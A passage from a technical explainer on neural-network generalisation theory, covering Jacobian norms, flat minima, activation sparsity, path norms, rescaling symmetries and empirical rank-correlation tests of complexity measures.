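Dherin and colleagues reach a similar prediction by a different argument. Gradient descent with finite steps approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss, the original loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of its gradient. The extra term contains the squared parameter Jacobians, each weighted by the squared error on its example and divided by the batch size. It therefore favours small parameter Jacobians while the network still makes errors, provided that the cross terms between examples and between classes are small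 or positive. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, explicitly penalising the weights, the layers' spectral norms or the loss gradient lowered geometric complexity. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, the effect of batch size was no longer clear.

### Inactive units receive no gradient

In a network with one hidden layer, an inactive unit adds nothing to the parameter Jacobian, because its slope and its output are both 0. An active unit contributes its output and the vector vⱼx. Without biases, this gives

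‖g(x)‖² = Σⱼ ( zⱼ² + vⱼ²‖x‖² ), with j running over the active units,

where zⱼ is the pre-activation. In the four-unit network, it is 9 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 29 at (1, 1) and 1 + 25 + 8 + 2 = 36 at (−1, −1).

No term in this sum is negative, so switching a unit off while everything else stays the same can never raise the norm of the parameter Jacobian. At zero training error, deactivating units is therefore one way to flatten the loss. It can still raise the norm of the input-output Jacobian if the unit was cancelling another unit's contribution.

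### Sparse activations in transformers

Transformers end up with few active units, although standard training doesn't explicitly require it. In some common models, only 10–20% of the activations in the feed-forward blocks are non-zero. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to flat minima, where small weight changes have little effect on the loss. Much of the paper is about ruling out other ways a block could become less sensitive to weight changes, such as smaller inputs or smaller weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values entering a block, stops the inputs from shrinking, and weights tend to grow during training. The remaining alternative is that gradients point in directions that the weight matrix shrinks strongly. But in a vision transformer and the language model T5,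 most of the relevant non-zero eigenvalues differed by a factor of at most 100 for most of training, which limits how much this could happen.

The theory covers fully connected networks with layer normalisation. For transformers, it also assumes noise in the weights during training, such as that from dropout. Its central theorem is a chain of upper bounds, so it shows that sparsity can produce flatness but does not show that flatness always requires sparsity.

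Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaced the inequalities with an equality in May 2026. A simplified version follows from the formula above. If k units are active, the incoming weights contribute k × ‖x‖² × (average vⱼ² of the active units) to the squared parameter Jacobian. Solving for k gives

active units = (incoming weights' share of ‖g(x)‖²) / ( ‖x‖² × average vⱼ² ).

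At (−1, −1) in the example, this is 10/(2 × 2.5) = 2. For deep networks, the derivative of the loss with respect to each unit's output replaces vⱼ, and the numerator becomes a weighted sum of the flatness of several losses. The result holds for ReLU blocks at any depth and after any number of ordinary SGD steps, but it covers only the training examples.

An identity like this can't show causation, so the explanation depends on measurements of how the numerator and denominator change. In these measurements, the denominator grew faster. This is a problem for the flat-minima account, because activations can become sparser this way without the loss becoming flatter.

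The 2026 paper also used the identity to design three architectural changes: a separate bias vector for each token, a lower limit on the scale in layer normalisation, and an activation function whose slope rises gradually. Together they improved sparsity over ordinary transformers by at least 36% at inference and 50% during training, on ImageNet-1K images and C4 web text. Greater sparsity can reduce computation, but it does not measure the generalisation gap.

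### When flat solutions memorise

Flatness does not always prevent a network from memorising its training data. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (October 2025), Liang, Cloninger and colleagues investigated which inputs it works for, using networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They counted a solution as flat if the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix was at most 2/η, the same limit as for the parabola above. In practice this eigenvalue often climbs during training to about 2/η and then stays there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

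When the inputs lie on a sphere, the condition does not prevent a network from fitting arbitrary labels. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n hidden units can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of length 1, with a largest eigenvalue of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest absolute value of any label. With labels of ±1 and large n, gradient descent is stable at this solution for learning rates up to almost 2.

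As in the earlier network that fits random labels, each example gets its own unit, which is inactive on all the others. Suppose the unit's pre-activation is 1 at its own example and its output weight is ±1. The output weight, the incoming weights and the threshold then each contribute 1 to the squared parameter Jacobian, so the trace is 3 (leaving out the constant added to the output), however random the labels are.

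The input-output Jacobian of this network is large at examples that lie close together, because their units need long incoming weight vectors and the Jacobian norm at each of these examples equals the length of its unit's vector. Ma and Ying's inequality still holds, because ‖W₁‖ is at least as large as the Jacobian norm. If no two examples have a dot product above 0.5, which is easy to arrange in high dimensions, weight vectors of length 2 are enough. The network then memorises arbitrary labels with a flat loss and a Jacobian norm of only 2 on the training data.

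A small Jacobian near the training examples says little about new inputs that lie far from all of them. Ma and Ying's own generalisation bound accordingly assumes that most new inputs lie close to a training example. Within a small distance δ, they can treat a shift in the input as a change in the first layer's weights, since

W₁(x + δ) = (W₁ + W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²) x.

But if the data vary in ten independent ways, halving the distance to the nearest training example takes about 1,000 times as much data.

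Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between data sets to how easily a single unit can separate a few examples from the rest. Their flatness condition limits a weighted path norm in which, other factors aside, each unit's weight is proportional to the square of the share of examples that activate it. A unit active on one example in 1,000 therefore counts about 250,000 times less than one active on half of them. If the inputs lie on a sphere, a unit's flat boundary can isolate any one of them. If they lie on a few lines through a high-dimensional space, the boundary cuts each line at most once and usually leaves many examples on either side.

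For inputs spread over a fixed number of m-dimensional balls, they prove that the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates, but the rate is slow. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for m = 1 and about 17 million times as much for m = 10.

They also trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on noisy labels in 50 dimensions. With inputs on a sphere, the mean squared error against the noise-free values ended at 1.02, about the variance of the noise, so the network had fitted the noise almost completely. With inputs on 20 lines, the error was 0.07. The network that memorised the noise had sparser activations, with most units active on fewer than 10% of the examples, whereas many units in the other network were active on 10–40%. In a test with 30,000 examples, gradient descent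 soon fitted noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs but took far longer to start overfitting on MNIST images, which suggests that real images are closer to the favourable case.

These results apply to networks with a single hidden layer and bound the largest eigenvalue rather than the trace, although the memorising network above is flat by either measure.

### Estimating the penalty

Training can also penalise the Jacobian directly by adding its squared Frobenius norm, averaged over the batch, to the loss. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network per output, which is 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with random projections. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry for each of the C outputs, and compute the gradient of the single number v·f(x) with respect to the input. This gradient is vᵀJ and needs one backward pass. Averaged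 over all directions, the product of two different entries of v is 0 and the square of each entry is 1/C. Therefore

‖J‖_F² = C × (average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over random v).

The Jacobian of the four hidden units at (1, 1) has a squared Frobenius norm of 25. The estimate is 36 if v picks out unit 1, 64 if it picks out unit 2, and 0 if it picks out unit 3 or 4, which average to 25. A single estimate is therefore unreliable, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With batches of 100 images and one projection per image, Hoffman and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and up to twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

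*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used a random projection without losing accuracy. In its tests with 2,000 MNIST training images, penalising the Jacobian of the scores worked somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities.

Random vectors can also be drawn in the input space, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) does this to leave the direction of the input itself out of the penalty. In a network without biases, f(x) = J(x)x, so the output determines the part of the Jacobian along the input. At (1, 1) in the example, the output of 7 fixes 24.5 of the squared Jacobian norm of 25, and the other 0.5 is at right angles to the input. An ordinary penalty would therefore mostly push the output towards zero.

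### What the penalties achieve

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on all 60,000 MNIST training images with different penalties. The table gives the results on test images.

| Penalty | Jacobian norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 98.9% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% |
| Jacobian | 1.1 | 99.0% |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1% |

The Jacobian penalty cut the norm by a factor of 30 and left accuracy almost unchanged. With only ten training images per class it raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5%, about as much as weight decay did, and the difference was within the margin of error. The clear benefit was that networks trained with the penalty were much more robust to random noise and to deliberately chosen disturbances.

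Wei and Ma saw larger gains on CIFAR-10 with a penalty motivated by their bound. Test error fell from 5.98% to 5.46% with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) and from 10.44% to 8.25% without it. In a network with layer normalisation, it fell from 6.20% to 5.57%. The gain was largest without augmentation, probably because augmentation already makes a network less sensitive to some changes in its input.

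The choice of norm may matter as well. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) penalised four norms of the Jacobian in a wide residual network. They proposed the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the vector of score changes caused by the most influential input value. For the Jacobian (3, 4) it is 4, while the Frobenius and spectral norms are both 5. They estimate it by using random vectors to find the most influential input, then computing the length for that input exactly.

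On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.5% without a penalty, 75.7% with a Frobenius or spectral norm penalty and 75.8% with an infinity norm penalty. These differences are no larger than the variation between the three runs per setting. The two-to-infinity penalty raised accuracy by up to one percentage point, even when updated only every 50 steps. It also raised accuracy under a two-step adversarial attack from 11.7% to 14.5%, compared with 13.3% for the Frobenius penalty. Nobody has yet shown that this ranking holds for other architectures, and the paper reporting these results is also the one proposing the two-to-infinity penalty.

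### Why a useful penalty is not an explanation

The MNIST table suggests that the Jacobian norm does not determine how well a network generalises, because accuracy does not consistently rise as the norm falls. Weight decay gave the best accuracy, although the resulting norm was four times that of the network trained with the Jacobian penalty. Dropout lowered both the norm and the accuracy. The accuracy differences are small, but the norms span a factor of 30.

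Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm in the table may reflect smaller scores, since dividing the output weights by 30 would lower the Jacobian norm of the scores by a factor of 30 without changing any predicted label. Some of the drop must be real, because the predicted labels also became more robust to noise, which rescaling the scores could not have caused. The penalty also changes the weights, the margins and the path of training, and any of these could explain a gain in accuracy.

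Hoffman and colleagues chose the penalty strength that did best on clean and noisy images. A much stronger penalty would push the network towards a constant output. So even if the penalty improves performance at the chosen strength, smaller Jacobians could go with worse performance at other strengths.

Networks already generalise without a Jacobian penalty. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Wei and Ma's network classified almost 90% of the test images correctly with no penalty, and adding one gained another 2.2 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy was about 76 points higher with real labels than with random ones, under the same training procedure.

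## Can the norms change while the network's function stays the same?

Most weight norms can grow by any factor while the network's function stays the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. The one-hidden-layer bound relies on the same property.

Suppose a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) are multiplied by c > 0 and its outgoing weights are divided by c. The unit's output becomes c times as large, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel this, so the network's function stays the same. The pre-activation keeps its sign, so the activation patterns do not change either. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, call two networks rescaling equivalent if a series of such steps turns one into the other.

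In the four-unit network, rescaling unit 1 by 10 changes its incoming weights from (3, 0) to (30, 0) and its output weight from 1 to 0.1. The output at (1, 1) is still 0.1·30 + 4 = 7, and the Jacobian is still (3, 4). But the Frobenius norm of the first layer rises from 7.14 to 30.7, while the output layer's norm falls only from 2.65 to 2.45 because the other three output weights are unchanged. The product of the two norms rises from 18.9 to 75.2.

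The table compares this with two other changes. In the third column of numbers, the whole first layer is multiplied by ten and the output layer is divided by ten, which also preserves the function. In the last column, only the output weights are multiplied by ten, which multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change the predicted labels.

| Measure | Original | Unit 1 × 10 | First layer × 10 | Scores × 10 |
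|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 58 | 948 | 5,100 | 751 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 18.9 | 75.2 | 18.9 | 189 |
| Product of spectral norms | 16.9 | 73.6 | 16.9 | 169 |
| Path norm | 14 | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| Jacobian norm at (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

All of these changes alter the sum of squared weights. Rescaling a whole layer leaves the products of norms unchanged, because one factor is multiplied by ten and the next is divided by ten, but rescaling a single unit changes them. Cheng and colleagues class the product of spectral norms as scale-invariant, which is correct only for the layer-wise rescaling they consider. Neither kind of rescaling changes the path norm or the input-output Jacobian.

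Measuring weights from their starting values makes the path norm depend on how the units are scaled. A unit that started at (0, −4.9), ended at (0, −5) and has an output weight of 1 adds 0.1 to the path norm of the change. Rescaling the unit by 10 moves it to (0, −50) with an output weight of 0.1, and its contribution rises to 0.1 × 45.1 ≈ 4.5. Flatness depends on the scaling too. At (1, 1), rescaling unit 1 by 10 raises the squared norm of the parameter Jacobian from 29 to 918, although the function is the same. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each derivative by the size of its own weight, so that the two factors of 10 cancel.

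The norm-based bounds still hold, because a bound for a class covers every function in the class, whichever weights represent it. One may therefore first rescale the network to the version with the smallest norm. With one hidden layer, that version is the *balanced* one, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. In the example those lengths are √3, 2, √2 and √5. Both layers then have a Frobenius norm of √14, and the product is 14, the same as the path norm. But if one compares networks by the norms of their trained weights without rescaling them first, part of the difference may be due to scaling.

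### Scores and normalisation layers

Dividing by the margin corrects for the last column of the table, but it requires choosing which margin to use. In their 2017 comparison of complexity measures, Neyshabur and colleagues used the fifth percentile of the training-set margins rather than the smallest, which a single odd example can determine. They found that any percentile between 0.1% and 10% gave nearly the same results. Dividing by the margin does not correct for rescaling single units, however, because rescaling unit 1 quadruples the product of Frobenius norms but leaves every margin unchanged.

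Normalisation layers also allow weight norms to change while the function stays the same. With batch normalisation, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten doesn't change its output, because the mean that the layer subtracts and the standard deviation that it divides by are also multiplied by ten. The next layer's weights don't have to change to compensate.

This also makes the weights drift. The loss is constant along the direction of such a weight vector w, so its gradient g is at right angles to w, and a plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

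‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay the norm can therefore only grow.

After training, a batch normalisation layer uses a stored mean and standard deviation, so it is an ordinary linear layer with a bias, and *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* treats it as one. Dividing the weights by the stored standard deviation removes the arbitrary factor. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, computes a new scale for every input, so it has no fixed number to divide by.

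### The path norm of a deep network

For a network of any depth, the path norm is

( Σ |product of the weights along the route|^q )^(1/q),

where the sum runs over all routes from an input to an output. A bias counts as a weight on a route that starts at its unit. The usual choices are q = 1, which gives 14 in the example, and q = 2, which gives 7.3. (The one-hidden-layer bound uses the length of each unit's incoming weights instead. In the example this agrees with q = 1, because each unit has only one non-zero incoming weight.)

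Rescaling a hidden unit cannot change this sum. A route through the unit uses exactly one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the route's product is multiplied by c and by 1/c, which cancel. The products for all other routes stay the same because they don't include the unit's weights.

Adding up the routes one by one is hopeless. ResNet18 has around 10⁵³ of them, by the count in Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), *Path-conditioned training*. But one forward pass is enough:

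1. Replace every weight w by |w|^q.
2. Feed in an input whose entries are all 1.
3. Add up the outputs and take the q-th root.

When no weights are negative and the input is positive, no pre-activation is negative, so the ReLUs have no effect and the network adds up the products over all routes. In the example with q = 2, the hidden units output 9, 16, 1 and 25. The squared output weights are 1, 1, 4 and 1, so the output is 9 + 16 + 4 + 25 = 54, and √54 ≈ 7.3.

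Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro show that the path norm is also the smallest value a cruder measure can take over all rescalings. This measure is the largest norm of any unit's incoming weights, including the output unit's, raised to the power of the depth. In the example with q = 1, scaling each hidden unit until its incoming weights add up to √14 makes the output weights add up to √14 as well, so the measure is (√14)² = 14, which equals the path norm.

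### Path norms of modern networks

Until 2023, the theory covered mostly plain layered networks. The toolkit paper by Gonon and colleagues extended it to any ReLU network whose connections form no loops. This includes networks with skip connections, biases, and average and max pooling, but not attention, so it excludes transformers. A max-pooling unit passes on only its largest input, so the forward pass would miss the other routes. Replacing the unit with a plain sum for this calculation fixes the problem.

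They also proved a generalisation bound for this family and computed it for ResNets trained on ImageNet. The bound is the product of the path norm (with q = 1), a factor for the loss, and a remaining factor that is only 0.088 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet152. The bound for ResNet18 would be informative if the path norm were at most about 10, but the path norm of the standard pretrained ResNet18 is 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the deeper ResNets, the path norm was too large for 32-bit numbers.

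Pruning reduced the path norm of ResNet18 a good deal, but it was still about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds of removing small weights and retraining. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the dense one. With q = 2 the dense network's norm is only 250, but the bound doesn't hold for q = 2. Invariance to rescaling removes one source of error but leaves a much bigger one, because the path norm counts inactive routes and ignores cancellation between routes.

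The path norm also depends on more than the function. Suppose we add two identical units to the four-unit network, both with incoming weights (1, 0), and with output weights of 5 and −5. They always cancel, so the function stays the same, but the path norm rises from 14 to 24. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, accept this dependence and regard it as the reason the path norm is a meaningful measure of complexity. That is hard to reconcile with the cancelling pair, which makes only the description of the function more complex. The input-output Jacobian doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the function.

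### Rescaling changes what happens next

Two rescaled versions of a network give the same output on every input, but their outputs differ after one training step. In the rescaled unit 1, the derivative is ten times smaller with respect to the incoming weights and ten times larger with respect to the output weight. Gradient descent therefore hardly changes the large incoming weights and changes the small output weight a lot.

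Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro tested how much such rescaling affects training, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. They picked 2,000 units at random and rescaled each by ten times a random factor, which left the network's initial function unchanged. Plain SGD did considerably worse from this unbalanced start, and its errors were often too large to fit on the plots. Their own method, Path-SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a sum over the routes through that weight. Rescaling the starting weights does not change its updates.

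In February 2026, Lebeurrier and colleagues used the symmetry in a method called PathCond, which rescales the units once, before training. When gradient descent updates the weights, it also changes the products along the routes, in a way that depends on the scaling. PathCond chooses the scaling that brings these changes as close as possible to those gradient descent would make if it acted on the products directly. The exact problem involves a matrix with one row per route, but with a suitable measure of distance this can be replaced by a matrix with one row per weight. PathCond keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, which takes one backward pass to compute. This leaves a convex problem with one variable per hidden unit. Solving it took between 22% and 103% of the time of one pass through CIFAR-10.

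With PathCond's scaling, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in up to 1.5 times fewer passes, and a convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy instead of 77%. Both results used a low learning rate of 0.001, and the advantage shrinks at higher rates. It also shrinks when all layers have about the same width and the usual starting variance, because the weights are then already close to PathCond's scaling.

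The original and rescaled networks had the same Jacobian and path norm before training, yet training led them to functions that generalised differently. A measure that ignores scaling is appropriate for a finished network, but it cannot detect a difference between the starting networks that affected the outcome.

### Does training settle the scale?

The objection so far is that someone could rescale the weights, but nobody does. Perhaps training always arrives at roughly the same scaling, which would make the norms of trained networks comparable.

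Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, gave this idea a mathematical basis. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same kind of law directly from the symmetry, for whole layers, and the argument works for a single unit too. Let w be the unit's incoming weights and v its outgoing ones. Rescaling the unit doesn't change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is zero at c = 1:

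w · (gradient for w) = v · (gradient for v).

Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w · (gradient for w), and ‖v‖² at the rate −2v · (gradient for v). These rates are equal, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant. Summing over units, the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers is also constant, and Du and colleagues extend this to convolutional layers. If these differences start small, they stay small as the weights grow, so the layers end up balanced.

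But the same law also preserves an imbalance. Unit 1 has a difference of 9 − 1 = 8 in its original form and about 900 after rescaling, and gradient flow would keep either value. Du and colleagues say that the common starting schemes give small differences, but this isn't always true. In a last hidden layer of 1,000 units feeding ten outputs, with the usual weight variance of 2/1,000, each unit's incoming weights have a squared length of about 2, and its outgoing weights about 0.02.

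Real training takes finite steps, which change the difference by η² times the gap between the two squared gradient norms. The smaller weights have the larger gradients, so this pushes towards balance, but slowly. With η = 0.01 and a loss derivative of 1 at the input (1, 1), one step lowers the difference of 900 by 0.09. Du and colleagues' proof that finite steps preserve near-balance covers only the simpler problem of matrix factorisation, with step sizes that shrink over time.

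Weight decay is more effective. It shrinks ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² at the same relative rate, so it shrinks their difference at that rate too. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, showed in October that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input and weight decay λ, the difference after time t under gradient flow is

e^(−2λt) × (difference at the start),

whatever the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common values for image classifiers, going from 900 to 1 takes about 68,000 steps, or 174 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. It takes longer if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds that the conserved differences also vanish at the optimum for convolutional ReLU layers, attention layers and classification layers trained with weight decay.

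Once a network with one hidden layer is balanced, its sum of squared weights is twice the path norm in the one-hidden-layer bound. In the example, balancing reduces the sum from 58 to 28, which is twice the path norm of 14. No rescaling gives a smaller sum, so penalising squared weights amounts to penalising that path norm, an equivalence that Li, Liu and Shi also note. In a balanced network with L layers, every layer has the same Frobenius norm, so the product of these norms is (S/L)^(L/2), where S is the sum of squared weights. With ten layers, increasing the sum by 10% increases the product by 61%.

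Weight decay also reduces the weights of dead units. Xu and colleagues note that only the decay acts on these units, so their contribution to the path norm shrinks like e^(−2λt). If all inputs to the four-unit network are positive, this effect alone lowers the path norm from 14 towards 7. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, 200 units fitted four training points within 447 passes. Over the next 80,000 passes, the weights shrank, the units gathered into two groups with nearly the same direction within each group, and the test error fell. So in this very small case, a smaller norm went with a simpler and better function.

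In larger networks the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues paired the length of the weight vector with a measure of sharpness and counted how often, of two networks, the one lower on both measures had the larger generalisation gap. For ResNet18 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, this happened in 3% of comparisons. They suggest that SGD with weight decay may keep the weights balanced, but they did not measure the balance. When they pooled networks from different sources, the rate rose to between 9% and 31%. With a norm computed from the network's scores instead of its weights, it stayed between 2% and 7%. The path norm was also inconsistent across settings, so scaling cannot be the only problem.

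The balancing argument also requires updates proportional to the gradient. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which breaks the equality between the two rates. Neither the conservation law nor the decay formula applies as it stands to networks trained with Adam, which include most language models.

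## Do weight norms rank trained networks by how well they generalise?

Most weight norms are poor at ranking trained networks by how well they generalise, and the product of spectral norms tends to rank them in reverse order. The path norm does better on average, but switching the optimiser can change it by a factor of thousands while barely affecting the test error.

### How to test a ranking

The test needs many networks that fit their training data about equally well but generalise differently. The *Kendall rank correlation*, τ, measures how well the order of their norms matches the order of their gaps by comparing the networks two at a time. A pair agrees if the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller gap. Then

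τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Take four networks:

| Network | Norm | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 points |
| B | 30 | 14 points |
| C | 25 | 16 points |
| D | 50 | 20 points |

Of the six pairs, only B and C disagree, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

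Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. With five repeats and a run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total and computed about 40 measures for each.

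The researchers stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks would have fitted it more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They also merged each batch normalisation layer into the neighbouring weights before computing any norm, which removes the arbitrary scaling of the weights that such layers allow.

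A single τ over all the networks can be misleading. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, so a measure that tracked depth but was otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting. They averaged it over all such groups for each setting, and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average.

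### What the scores were

The table gives the averaged score of several measures on CIFAR-10, and the number of settings for which the correlation had the wrong sign.

| Measure | Averaged score | Settings with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound, as in Bartlett and colleagues | −0.43 | 7 of 7 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.34 | 6 of 7 |
| Number of parameters | −0.15 | 2 of 7 |
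| Length of the weight vector | 0.05 | 2 of 7 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.12 | 3 of 7 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.29 | 0 of 7 |
| Path norm | 0.31 | 0 of 7 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.52 | 0 of 7 |

Ignoring ties, a score of −0.43 means that the spectral bound ordered about 28% of the pairs correctly. It did worst on depth, where it scored −0.91, the same as the parameter count. Each extra layer added a factor to the product, while the deeper networks had smaller gaps. The bound also did badly on dropout (−0.76) and learning rate (−0.67). More dropout generally shrank the gap but increased the norms, which surprised Jiang and colleagues because a larger norm should mean more capacity.

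The result for the distance from the starting weights is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because measuring from there makes some bounds much tighter. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, doesn't fully explain the result, because the correlation was also negative among the networks trained without it.

The product of Frobenius norms fails mainly on depth. Squaring the product, taking the L-th root for a network with L layers and multiplying by L raises the averaged score from 0.12 to 0.38, because the correlation for depth goes from −0.91 to 0.91. The corrected quantity is the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling whole layers can reach. The Euclidean norm of the weight vector scored only 0.05, which suggests that uneven scaling between layers makes that norm rank networks less well in practice.

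The path norm had the right sign for every setting, but much of its score came from depth, where it reached 0.93. Its average over the other six settings was 0.21, which means it put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Its score for the learning rate was only 0.05. The size of the gradient with respect to the input, which is related to the Jacobian norm, did about as well as the path norm, scoring 0.34 against 0.30 on average over five repeats.

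The best measure in the table, a sharpness measure, scores 0.52. It is based on the largest change in the weights, relative to each weight's size, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Ranking the networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise of two percentage points would score slightly less, 0.49. But the measure's advantage depends on when training stops. At a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its score fell to 0.26, while the path norm's rose to 0.35.

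Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information each measure carries about which network has the larger gap, regardless of whether a higher value goes with a larger or smaller gap. The spectral bound beat the other norms on this test because it was reliably wrong, so reversing its ranking would give a fair predictor for these networks. But no theory predicts that a larger product of spectral norms should improve generalisation, so there would be little reason to trust the reversed measure elsewhere.

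### The worst setting instead of the average

An average can hide a setting in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for such settings in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared configurations that differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks from different random seeds for each configuration, so comparing two configurations gave 100 pairs of networks. They recorded how often a measure ranked these pairs wrongly, giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in generalisation gap and discarding pairs whose difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

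Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in its worst comparison, while a coin flip would be wrong half the time.

This is a harsh standard, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail a measure. The breakdown by setting says more:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow networks with few units.
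- For changes in the learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others.
- For changes in depth, many measures failed in most comparisons. One based on flatness did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely from 4 to 5.
- Width barely affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons rose above the noise, so these experiments say little about it.

The 2020 study's learning-rate result looks more favourable to norms than Jiang and colleagues' 2019 result, but most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout and none of those in the 2020 study did. In both studies, on average, the path norm performed well and the product of spectral norms performed poorly.

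Dziugaite and colleagues also give a reason why a norm might predict well in one experiment and fail in another. Suppose a linear classifier is trained to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class. A short vector means that the classes are far apart, and the error has a provable bound proportional to the vector's length. But rescaling the trained vector changes this "bound" without changing any predictions. The length reflected how the data and the training method interacted, so it can predict the error only as long as the training method stays the same.

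### Large changes in the norm, small changes in the error

Ranking tests record which of two values is larger but not the size of the difference. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) examined how much complexity measures change when the test error does not. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. They then changed only the optimiser or only the learning rate. The table gives the path norm with squared weights (q = 2), divided by the square root of the number of training examples.

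| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 10⁵ at first | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls and rises |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ at first | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error curves barely differed. Dividing by the square root of the sample size accounts for only a factor of 22 in the last column, so the path norm itself changed a lot. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help. Zhang and Louis suspect that each optimiser tends to find a different kind of solution, as happens in linear regression, where the same norm can keep growing with more data or level off depending on which solution training reaches.

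A second experiment shows the problem more clearly. ResNet-50s were trained on 10,000 MNIST digits in two classes, once with the original images and once after the pixels of the training and test images were scrambled independently, which leaves almost nothing to learn.

| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD with momentum | 2.2% | 2,980 | 10.1% |
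| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 10.1% |
| Scrambled | SGD with momentum | 46.0% | 117 | 50.4% |
| Scrambled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 50.4% |

On the original images, the path norm was about 17,000 times smaller with Adam than with SGD. Destroying the signal took the networks from almost no errors to near guessing, but it reduced the path norm under both optimisers.

The last column contains a PAC-Bayes bound that does not use the trained weights at all. It depends on the probability P that a network with random weights happens to fit all n training labels, and for large n it is roughly

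error ≤ 1 − exp(−log(1/P)/n).

If P is e^(−1000) and n is 10,000, the error is at most about 10%. Zhang and Louis computed P with an approximation for infinitely wide networks. The bound put MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and rose as they randomised more labels. But P depends only on the architecture and the data, so the bound is the same for SGD and Adam. Jiang and colleagues' test mostly requires ranking networks that differ only in their training, which this bound can't do.

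### Drift and label noise

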